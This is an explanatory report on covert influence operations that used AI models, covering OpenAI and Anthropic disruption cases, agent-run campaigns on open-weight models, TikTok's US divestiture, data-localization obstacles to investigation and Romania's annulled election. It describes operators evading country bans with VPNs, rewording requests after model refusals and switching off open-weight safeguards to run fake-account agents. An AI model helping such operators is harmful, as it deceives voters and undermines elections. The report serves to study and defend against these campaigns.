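None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. Some read like machine translations from a Slavic language. One called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI found the website by investigating AI-generated social media posts, so the operators exposed a large project by using ChatGPT for a small part of it.

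The campaign's posts typically got few views, although Telegram channels linked to the operators had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI could not establish how the operators were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. The website continued to publish after OpenAI closed the accounts.

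### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The operators of Dark Clark used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from Russia. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and, in some cases, to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a research group called the Social Research Center through an invented manager, "Mia Clark". In public, the centre studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. It hired local researchers, who conducted interviews and wrote most of the centre's material themselves. As far as OpenAI can tell, these researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

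The campaign's best-documented success was a hoax in Peru. In internal reports, the operators said they had emailed schools in May from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet reported on one such event. A Polish outlet then covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

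Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI rated Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating is fair under the scale's rules, since one politician's reaction is enough, but it does not show that AI was responsible for the operation's effect. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use ChatGPT to create campaign material. The Peruvian hoax mainly required an email account and some knowledge of old quarrels between Poles and Ukrainians.

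*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that, for other stories, the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

Bogus Bylines relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve their long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 articles under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages.

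The figure of 100 overstates how often the operators fooled an editor. It includes republished articles, and one of the seven posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review. Still, Linvill told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English good enough for real outlets. ChatGPT gave the operators the fluency that the first Takaichi hashtag lacked.

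The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, and hardly anyone responded. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. As with the Rybar tweets, both were made with the same AI tool, so the articles probably rated higher because the outlets already had readers. OpenAI has seen this pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years.

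### What the supplier of a model sees

One of Anthropic's nine influence cases shows how much of an operation's management can pass through a model.

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to run the daily output of Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, founded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. To listeners, it seemed to be a local station with pro-Russian and anti-French opinions. Anthropic saw employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user also had Claude score journalists' articles and recommend which journalists to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scores were politically weighted, the user gave the criteria neutral names but kept using them.

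Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the operation's content every day. Anthropic also linked the user to Politology, the organization that OpenAI suspects may be connected to Dark Clark, so the two companies may have seen different parts of the same network.

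Anthropic found this operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a campaign in Kenya. A supplier has the records but may not know which of its many users to examine. It also has to search other platforms to see what happened to the content after the operators published it.

| Evidence | Supplier of a hosted model | Social platform |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, target lists and staff records | Yes, if the operators used the model for them | No |
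| Reports to superiors or clients | Yes, if the operators used the model for them | No |
| Drafts and rejected requests | Yes | No |
| Device and connection records of fake accounts | No, only those of its own users | Yes |
| Views, shares and replies | Only what is public | Yes |

If the operators run an open-weight model on their own machines, only the public information in the middle column remains. The platform's column stays the same.

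Like the Chinese police reports, these documents were written to impress superiors or clients, so their claims of success are unreliable. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had not caused.

In Anthropic's Malaysian case, the software itself inflated engagement figures. An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build an election-manipulation service that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Its dashboards displayed likes and views for each politician it promoted, with figures in the millions for one senior official. But clients could set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million for the prime minister, so the service generated at least some of the apparent popularity itself. Anthropic could not verify the totals and found no evidence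 that the campaign had reached genuine communities.

Investigators can still use such reports as a list of leads, as OpenAI did with the claim about Peruvian schools.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on four influence campaigns that used AI agents, which are AI models connected to software that lets them carry out a series of actions with little human input. The report, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), relies on US officials and security researchers, many of them unnamed. They said the operators had downloaded Chinese open-weight models and used them to build hundreds of agents, which opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted about politics and coordinated their messages. In most of the campaigns, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

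Investigators traced one campaign to the Chinese state, one to the Iranian state and two to private companies in Israel. The Iranian campaign ran in the first half of 2026, and its accounts had nearly 80,000 followers. The accounts posed as Americans in large cities, shared popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians.

That is a large following compared with those of most fake accounts described so far, but it is hard to interpret. The total combines the followers of many accounts, so it may count the same person several times, and some followers may have been fake. It also does not show how many people read the posts. The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude.

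The Times linked one of the Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. According to a US official, its agents created thousands of accounts and posted comments about Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denied running influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had been testing DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, for defensive research.

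Sellek's description also differs from the official's on a point that affects how new the campaign was. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents had little success. If he is right, the agents ran the accounts but did not open them. Neither version is certain, because the company had an interest in playing down what it did and the official spoke anonymously.

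Meta had already reported the change in August, calling bad actors' experiments with AI a "technically significant development" and describing AI as part of "automated systems that can produce, adapt, and distribute content". It identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI but did not explain how they used it. The report therefore supports the general account in the Times but does not confirm that agents handled every stage.

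### Do the bans push operators out of sight?

The known campaigns only partly fit the idea that country bans are the main reason operators use open-weight models. If bans were the main reason, operators in excluded countries would use these models most, and operators elsewhere would mostly use ChatGPT or Claude.

| Campaign | Did a country ban apply? | Models used |
|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute, Dark Clark | Yes, but the operators got around it | ChatGPT |
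| Bogus Bylines | Yes, but the operators got around it | ChatGPT |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Yes, but the operators got around it | Claude |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Yes, but the operator got around it | ChatGPT refused to plan it, and the unit probably used Chinese models instead |
| Chinese agent campaign | Yes | Chinese open-weight models |
| Iranian agent campaign | Yes | Chinese open-weight models |
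| IntelEye | No | DeepSeek |

IntelEye is the clearest counterexample to the argument that country bans push operators to open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve Israel, so no ban pushed the company to DeepSeek. The Chinese campaign is also weak evidence for the argument, because Chinese operators might well choose Chinese models even if they could use any model. The Iranian agent campaign fits best, but other Iranians were using ChatGPT and Claude during the same months despite the ban.

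The table is biased towards hosted American models because OpenAI and Anthropic can report only the operators they catch. Propagandists who moved to an open-weight model would be missing. The table therefore shows that operators can keep using hosted models despite a ban, but not what share of them do.

Of the reasons for switching to open-weight models, fewer refusals has the best evidence. In the Takaichi case, a refusal rather than the country ban kept ChatGPT out of the planning. The operators of the agent campaigns switched off their models' safeguards, which users of hosted chatbots normally cannot do. Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had wanted to study how people could misuse models "with insufficient safeguards". He offered this as a defence, but it also means that weak safeguards were part of the reason for choosing DeepSeek.

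Refusals do not always drive operators away, though. In the Central African and Malaysian cases, the operators kept using Claude, rewording their requests or settling for something milder.

Secrecy is a plausible motive for using open-weight models, but there is less evidence for it. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that no company can shut down a model running on private hardware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, writing about cyberattacks, suggests that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Neither cites an operator who switched for that reason. Dark Clark's operators typed reports for their superiors into ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had been publicly exposing people who did such things for more than two years. Linvill compared them to office workers looking for a shortcut. Operators who haven't been caught may be more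 careful, and may well behave differently.

Cost is even harder to judge. An agent that runs an account all day calls a model far more often than a person generating a batch of tweets, so a free model should save money on a large campaign. But the operator still has to buy or rent hardware, and no one has published an operator's budget. The price of a hosted model did not deter LKM Company, a French advertising agency that Anthropic caught using Claude and whose network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Bangladesh, one operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, partly to get around usage limits, which suggests that such limits can be a nuisance but were not enough to make this operator stop using Claude.

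Operators also move between hosted services. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and made videos with other companies' AI tools. In the Kenyan case, moving to a second company's service did not prevent detection. Anthropic was also monitoring its service, and it found the campaign because OpenAI had warned it about an operator who kept returning to ChatGPT.

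The bans may have a larger indirect effect. RTÉ reports that the absence of ChatGPT spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Chinese companies had many other reasons to build models, and some gave theirs away. But if the bans contributed at all, they gave operators everywhere more tools to choose from, including operators in Israel and elsewhere who never faced a ban.

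A better test would track which tools operators used before and after a company tightened its rules, and compare them with similar operators whom the change did not affect. Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 could serve as the dividing date, but nobody appears to have collected the data. For now, the country bans look like a weak direct cause of operators' use of open-weight models. Refusals probably matter more, as does the improvement of open-weight models, which are now good enough to run accounts. Lifting the bans would therefore bring few operators back to models that the companies can monitor unless the companies also refused fewer requests, which would help the operators too.

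Country bans also miss many operators. Five of Anthropic's nine influence cases involved either operators in France, Turkey, Bangladesh and Kenya or a campaign directed by United Arab Emirates officials. None of these countries is among the four that The Decoder names.

### What the platforms can still detect

Social media companies, US intelligence agencies and outside researchers traced all four agent campaigns, even though the campaigns ran on models that no American AI company could monitor. Such operations can therefore be detected, although there may be others that nobody has found. Detection took time, and the Iranian accounts gathered their 80,000 followers before they were traced.

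Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, and that company can keep records of their use. But a Chinese host has little reason to share those records with US or EU investigators.

Platforms can look for signs of an influence operation that would be the same whichever model wrote the text, including an open-weight one. The LKM network's websites revealed their coordination on 11 September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The roughly 70 sites looked independent but shared hosting, and the agency had registered them all within ten weeks. Most of the fake accounts that promoted them dated from June and July 2025.

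Location data helps too. One of the seven invented journalists in Bogus Bylines, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. X labelled his account as connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram labelled his account there as based in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Such labels can be wrong, as the Scottish cases showed, but an editor who saw both would have had good reason to ask questions before publishing.

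Agents may weaken some of these signs. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Times that agents can look more like human users. They can easily vary their wording and timing, so identical posts will probably become less common. Agents still need accounts, devices and connections, and the platforms hold records of all three.

Platforms are less able to discover who ordered an operation and why. Even with access to the operators' prompts, OpenAI could not identify the commercial group it thinks was behind Bogus Bylines. In Peru, the platforms had little to examine because the hoax began with an email and spread through news sites. Nobody had publicly attributed it to Russia until OpenAI read the operators' account of it. If the operators had written that account with a model on their own computer, the school event would probably still look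 like a local mistake.

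## TikTok in the United States and rules on where data is kept

Who owns a social platform and where it keeps its records of accounts and connections affect who can investigate a covert network. In the United States, both issues arose over TikTok, the short-video app created by the Beijing company ByteDance. A mostly American-owned joint venture took over the US operation in January 2026 and holds Americans' data, but ByteDance still owns the algorithm that chooses their videos. That algorithm is an AI system, but little of the evidence below concerns AI-written propaganda.

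### From the 2024 law to the joint venture

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The law forbids app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance gives up control in a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app. The sale must also rule out any "operational relationship" between the US business and its former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. Companies that break the law face fines of up to $5,000 per US user, or a theoretical $850 billion for 170 million users.

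Lawmakers feared that China's government would obtain Americans' personal data, since Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services. They also feared that China would make ByteDance promote or suppress videos without viewers knowing. A federal appeals court accepted both reasons for the law in December 2024. According to the court's opinions, by Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024), Americans would still be free to watch Chinese propaganda, and the law targeted only China's "ability to manipulate that content covertly". The US government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok do this in the United States.

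In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. The ruling, issued on 17 January 2025, relied only on the government's concern about data collection. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's other reason, preventing covert manipulation of content. He wrote that what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another calls "editorial discretion".

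TikTok went offline the next day and came back within hours, after President-elect Donald Trump promised more time. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if binding sale agreements were in place. Trump issued five extensions during 2025 and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) examined the letters in which the attorney general justified this to companies such as Apple and Google. He argued that her theory would let a president nullify Congress's foreign-affairs powers at will.

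The deal closed on 22 January 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45%. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third. The law treats only China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as foreign adversaries, so it does not restrict MGX's stake.

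The table shows how the two sides divide the work, mainly according to the joint venture's announcement, which Silver Lake published.

| Function | Joint venture | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Majority-American board | 19.9% stake, and the head of its global TikTok business sits on the board |
| US user data | Controls it, in Oracle's US cloud | No direct access, according to the joint venture |
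| Recommendation algorithm | Retrains and runs a licensed copy | Owns it |
| Source code | Reviews it with Oracle's help | Still develops much of it, according to a lawsuit |
| Content moderation | Decides policy and removals | No stated role |
| Advertising, shopping and marketing | None stated | Runs them through US subsidiaries |
| Connection with TikTok elsewhere | None stated | Manages it through US subsidiaries |

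Some US employees therefore still work for ByteDance. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations* reports that they received notices moving them to a separate company that ByteDance owns.

The administration considers the separation complete. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the ban on TikTok on federal employees' work phones no longer applied. The following month, Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that they could allow the app. The Office of Legal Counsel took its facts about data security from a letter by the joint venture's general counsel.

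*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) gives a very different account, alleging that ByteDance and the joint venture share AI models, internal software and legal staff. It also alleges that the joint venture's data scientists are so inexperienced that ByteDance employees, some of them in China, help them write searches of American user data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance. The lawyer Brendan Ballou filed the motion in a lawsuit on behalf of two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee.

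These allegations come from people with a financial interest in the case, and no court has tested them. The allegations and the general counsel's letter could both be true. The letter says that the joint venture bars ByteDance's staff from *directly* accessing or retrieving data, which would not rule out a colleague in California running the search and sending the totals to Beijing. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors had filed too late and lacked standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). The appeals court passed that request to a panel of judges in July, and the case was still open later that month, according to Vamshidhar and Ligon's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026).

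Before the law, TikTok tried to wall off US data in a plan called Project Texas, which is a precedent for separation that exists mainly on paper. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that the US data team had its own version of the company's chat system, hosted by Oracle, but usually used the version ByteDance controlled in China because colleagues elsewhere could not join the US one.

### Is anyone steering the feed?

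Fears about the misuse of TikTok user data have a factual basis. In 2022 ByteDance confirmed that employees had looked up journalists' TikTok data, apparently to find out who was leaking to them. This shows that people inside the company could misuse the data, though not that the Chinese government obtained it. Covert steering of what users see is much harder to establish, because an odd-looking feed can have many causes.

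A recommendation system usually works in stages. It gathers candidate videos, drops those that break a rule, and ranks the rest by how likely the viewer is to watch or react. The joint venture says it retrains the algorithm on US data, which would change the algorithm's predictions about viewers. But someone could still hide a topic with a rule in the code at the second stage, and retraining would not remove that rule.

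In a letter to the joint venture, the Democratic senator Edward Markey asks which stages it is retraining (Markey, 2026). He also doubts that reviewing the source code will help. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines, and Oracle once thought that reviewing the code would take three years. Markey imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security update, which would force the joint venture to either release the update unchecked or leave its users exposed.

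Much of this argument comes from the Justice Department. In 2024, one of its officials told the appeals court that code review could not establish that TikTok's features would serve benign ends. The government was then rejecting safeguards that Fortune (2026) says closely resemble those in the final deal. Two years later, the department said that ByteDance had not developed the US app, citing the retraining as a reason. The change in ownership since 2024 matters, but the code is no easier to inspect.

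The best-known evidence that TikTok steered its feed comes from the Network Contagion Research Institute, a US group that studies online manipulation. In 2023 it compared the number of posts with particular hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Instagram had roughly twice as many posts on many popular subjects, but its lead was far larger on subjects that Beijing dislikes, such as Tibet and the Hong Kong protests.

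Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Instagram had been collecting posts since 2010, years before TikTok arrived. A topic that peaked before TikTok was popular would have fewer posts there. The apps' user bases also differ by country. India banned TikTok in 2020, for example, which probably removed many people who post about Tibet. Given these objections, the hashtag counts cannot show suppression. TikTok then removed the search function from the tool the researchers had used, which made the comparison harder to repeat or refute.

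The institute answered part of the criticism in later work. For *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025), Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and searched for four terms: Tibet, Tiananmen Square, Uyghur and Xinjiang. TikTok returned much less material critical of China than the other two platforms. The researchers then checked whether users preferred the favourable videos. They inferred manipulation because critical videos on TikTok attracted more likes and comments, yet favourable ones were more common in the results.

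That is the strongest public evidence for steering, but it leaves other explanations open. TikTok may rank videos by watch time, which outsiders cannot see. If pro-China accounts upload travel videos from Xinjiang in bulk, a neutral search will return many of them, so the pattern could come from those accounts as well as from TikTok's owner. New accounts that search for political terms also behave unlike most users, who watch whatever the feed plays next.

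A survey of 1,214 Americans in the same paper found that heavy TikTok users rated China's human-rights record more favourably. The survey cannot show that TikTok changed anyone's mind, because people who already like China may spend more time on the app, and young people may differ from older ones in both their TikTok use and their views of China.

Other audits have looked for bias in how TikTok recommends videos about American politics. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites one study in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning videos for new users but gave established users more of what they already agreed with. In another, it recommended right-leaning videos even to accounts that had started with left-leaning ones. These studies suggest that the feed has a slant, but not that anyone chose it, since the cause may simply be that angry videos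 hold attention better.

The change of owner has also given Americans reason to suspect the new owners. According to the lawsuit, several of the buyers, or their leaders, had given money to Trump's political causes or dealt with his family's businesses. Days after the deal closed, some users could not search for certain topics, and new videos appeared to have no views. TikTok blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre, but users may be unable to tell a technical fault from political suppression.

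*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), a more systematic check, compared the reach of videos on opposing sides of three contested political topics and found no evidence of moderate or large suppression of either side. Oppositional videos got more reactions per view. The audit could have missed a small effect or one confined to a topic it did not cover, and it did not measure the comments under the videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) suggests that the app can show different users different partisan comments under the same video, though its political test covered only five videos.

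### Operators who need only accounts

An outside influence operator does not need help from the algorithm's owner. Anyone who can open a TikTok account can upload a video, and the change of ownership did nothing to prevent that. X, Facebook and Instagram had fake accounts even though they were American-owned.

TikTok publishes regular reports on the covert networks it removes. For each network, it gives the country it thinks the operators worked from, the audience they targeted, the number of accounts and their combined followers. One network it reported in 2024 had only 16 accounts, which operated from China, targeted Americans and had about 110,000 followers in total. The accounts praised Chinese policy and culture, and impersonated well-known American creators to build an audience.

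TikTok's exposure of the network is some evidence against the strongest version of the steering theory, since a company wholly under Beijing's control would have had little reason to expose it. But TikTok was then fighting the ban in court and wanted to look vigilant. TikTok's reports also count followers rather than views and usually omit the account names, so outsiders can't check the findings or look for accounts that TikTok missed.

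The new arrangement may make such networks harder to find. Investigators detect them largely by linking accounts, for example through a shared device or internet address. If an operator runs 12 accounts from one phone, seven aimed at Americans and five at Canadians, a team that sees all 12 can compare 66 pairs of accounts. If one team sees only the seven and another only the five, they can compare 21 and 10 pairs respectively, less than half the original total. Both teams may then have too few links to notice a network.

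It is unclear whether the US and global teams still share these signals. The joint venture decides content moderation in the United States, while ByteDance's subsidiaries manage the connection with TikTok elsewhere. Neither has published an arrangement for passing on suspicious addresses or devices. Markey asked what data would flow back to ByteDance, by what route and how often, and requested an answer by 18 June 2026. The lawsuit claims that both companies use the same app, which suggests that sharing would be technically easy.

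Sharing data with ByteDance's investigators might be illegal. The 2024 law lists a data-sharing agreement as an example of the relationship it forbids, and it makes no exception for security work. The joint venture will probably catch fewer cross-border networks if it obeys the law strictly, but cooperating closely with ByteDance's investigators would bring it closer to what the lawsuit describes. The companies could reduce the problem by publishing technical details of each network, though the networks' operators would read them too.

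This matters outside the United States as well, most obviously after Romania annulled a presidential election in which TikTok played a central part.

### One network in four jurisdictions

TikTok's arrangement is a form of data localization because it keeps Americans' records in the United States and restricts who abroad can see them. Many countries now have data localization rules, and a single investigation can be subject to several of them.

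In a hypothetical case, a network targets British voters. It has a website posing as a local newspaper, the *Leeds Ledger*, which went online on 1 February, and 60 social media accounts that promote its articles. A researcher in London spots the network in April and reports it to the police. They open a case in May, and the evidence is in four countries.

| Record | Where | Main obstacle | Route for British police |
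|---|---|---|---|
| Logins of the 60 accounts | United States | Limits on whom the police may target | Order sent directly to the platform |
| Name behind the web address | Germany | Privacy law hides it from the public | Request to the registrar or the German authorities |
| Administrator's visits to the web server | Brazil | The host deletes logs after six months | Preservation request, then a treaty request |
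| Payment for the website | China | The company needs government approval | Treaty request |

Under US law, the researcher has no right to the login records, but the platform may choose to give them to a private person. In serious cases, British police can use a 2022 agreement between Britain and the United States to send an order directly to an American company, but they may not use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States. If the evidence points to a contractor in Ohio, they have to use the slower treaty process.

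A US rule on bulk data, in force since April 2025, bans or restricts certain deals that would give China, Russia, Iran or three other countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds run from about 100 people for genetic data to 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, so a set of identifiers from sixty fake accounts is far too small to be covered. The rule could affect a company that sells large datasets of user identifiers to researchers abroad, because its contracts must forbid buyers from reselling the data to those countries.

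Until 2018, anyone could use a public directory called WHOIS to look up who had registered a web address. Operators often gave false details, but researchers could still use those details to link sites. If the *Leeds Ledger* and nine other sites gave the same invented name and email address, the researcher could find all ten in minutes. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect that May, registrars hid these details. The law protects people's data, not companies', but many registrars hid both because they could not easily tell them apart.

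The researcher can still ask the registrar for the name and explain why. A newer EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires the registrar to reply to legitimate requests within 72 hours, but it may refuse. In the meantime, the researcher must rely on details that remain public, such as registration dates and shared hosting. These were enough to connect the roughly 70 sites in the LKM network, but they would work less well against an operator who spread registrations over a year and used several hosts.

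The problem in Brazil is time, because the law requires commercial online services to keep access logs for only six months, and a court must order their release. The records of the administrator's first visits, when a careless operator is most likely to have forgotten the VPN, will be gone by August. A formal request under a mutual legal assistance treaty passes from the police to a central authority in London, then to its counterpart in Brasília and a Brazilian court. In 2013 a White House review group found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that pace, a request sent in May would get an answer the following March.

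Britain and Brazil both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which offers a partial remedy. British police can ask Brazil, through a 24-hour contact point, to have the logs preserved. The host must keep them for at least 60 days, and for longer once the formal request arrives. This works only if the police know in time which company hosts the site, and the site's operators may have hidden the host behind another service.

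Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without the government's approval, so the payment company cannot lawfully help without it. The government might approve a request if the operators were ordinary fraudsters, but presumably not if they worked for a provincial police force like the one in OpenAI's February report. Because the rule covers only data stored in China, foreign investigators might be able to get a copy of the same payment record from a subsidiary in Singapore.

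A more basic limitation of all these treaties is that they serve criminal investigations, while much influence work is legal. Posting under a false name is not a crime in most democracies. Britain made foreign interference an offence in 2023, but only where a foreign power is involved. The police must therefore suspect a foreign power before they can get the records that would show whether one is involved. Researchers and platforms cannot use the treaties.

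States are trying to speed up access to evidence held abroad. A second protocol to the Budapest Convention, open for signature since 2022, would let investigators ask a foreign registrar directly who registered a web address, though only between countries that ratify it. Under an EU regulation that applies from August 2026, a French prosecutor can order a service provider in Germany to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Britain is outside that system. A United Nations cybercrime convention, which states began signing in 2025, would extend evidence-sharing to many more governments, and human-rights groups fear some of them would use it to pursue critics abroad.

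The British police could probably use the American logins, the German registration and the Brazilian server logs to show that one team ran all 60 accounts and the website, and perhaps which city it worked in. The missing payment record is the one most likely to show who hired the team.

### Localization and defence

Peter Swire, a privacy scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a member of that White House review group, and several co-authors have studied how localization affects cybersecurity. They focus on "hard" localization, or rules that forbid any export of data. Their work concerns hacking, so applying it to influence operations is an inference.

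In *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity*, first released in 2022, Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo examined whether a ban on exporting data would interfere with the measures in ISO 27002, an international standard for protecting an organization's information. They concluded that it would interfere with 13 of the standard's 14 groups of measures. For example, a company could not watch for intruders across all its offices from one place. It might also have to do without the best foreign security firms, and could share less information about attacks with other organizations.

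In a second paper, *Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (2024), Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and four others used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, to work out which data defenders need against those techniques. In threat hunting, for example, analysts search their own records for an intruder who has set off no alarm. An analyst who learns of a new technique from an attack in India will want to search the logs in France for the same traces. If the data cannot leave either country, nobody sees that the same group attacked in both.

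The reasoning is convincing, and the 12 accounts on one phone illustrate the same problem, but it rests on checklists rather than measurement. Neither paper compares breaches before and after a localization law, so they show how security could suffer but not how much it does. A security measure counts as affected whether localization makes it slightly awkward or impossible. Three of the second paper's co-authors also worked for CrowdStrike, a security company whose business depends on analysing data from many countries together. They had an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make them wrong, and they know the work at first hand.

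### The case for keeping data at home

A main argument for localization is that it protects people from foreign governments. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States, ruling that American surveillance law did not adequately protect the people whose data was sent. The TikTok law rests on much the same worry about China. An influence operator could also use leaked or purchased personal data to choose targets, so keeping data out of reach may prevent some harm.

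The other argument for storing data locally is that it gives the authorities easier access. When India's central bank ordered payment companies in 2018 to store their Indian payment data only in India, it said that it needed "unfettered supervisory access". That demand is understandable, given how long treaty requests take. If the *Leeds Ledger* had paid for its website through a company with records in Britain, the police could have had the payer's name within days.

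Local storage helps the police only when the relevant records belong to local people or companies. Foreign influence operators typically register, pay and connect from somewhere else, and their own country's localization rule then helps keep their records from investigators abroad. The same rule gives that country's police access to the records of everyone who lives there, including its critics.

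The location of a server doesn't determine who can read the data on it. Under a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, American companies must produce data they control in response to a valid US order, wherever they store it. A European government therefore can't put data beyond the reach of American courts by making an American company keep it in Frankfurt. If the former TikTok employee is right, data on the servers that Oracle runs for TikTok can similarly still be reached from abroad.

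## Responses to election interference in Romania and Moldova

The governments of Romania and Moldova have both accused Russia of running covert campaigns in their elections. Romania published its evidence ten days after people voted in the 2024 presidential election, which its Constitutional Court then annulled. In Moldova, police, journalists and researchers exposed several campaigns shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2025, and the result stood. Neither country blocked TikTok, so these cases mainly show how quickly evidence reached the people who could act on it. AI-generated content was a small part of what investigators found.

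### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending at all. The official response took just over three weeks:

- *Late November.* Romania's broadcasting council asked the European Commission to investigate TikTok, and the deputy head of the telecoms regulator called for the app's suspension.
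- *4 December.* President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports by the intelligence services and the interior ministry.
- *5 December.* The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on election risks.
- *6 December.* The Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the vote, two days before the runoff. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in it.
- *17 December.* The Commission opened a formal case against TikTok.

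The declassified files described more than 25,000 TikTok accounts in a coordinated campaign for Georgescu, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards* reports that the files also alleged payments of $381,000 to influencers. Officials traced the money to Bogdan Peschir, a Romanian businessman. Peschir says he enjoys tipping influencers with his own money and happens to be a fan of Georgescu, ChainCatcher reports.

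VSquare credits the campaign with lifting Georgescu's support from 5% to 23% in three weeks. The 5% figure presumably comes from polls, which may have missed supporters he already had. Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. To put him in the runoff, the campaign needed to supply about one in six of his votes if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home, or about half as many if they would otherwise have voted for Ciolacu.

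### The evidence on Russian direction

The published files compared the campaign with earlier Russian operations but contained no proof that a Russian agency had ordered or paid for it. Later inquiries have found stronger evidence that someone manipulated TikTok than that Russia directed the campaign.

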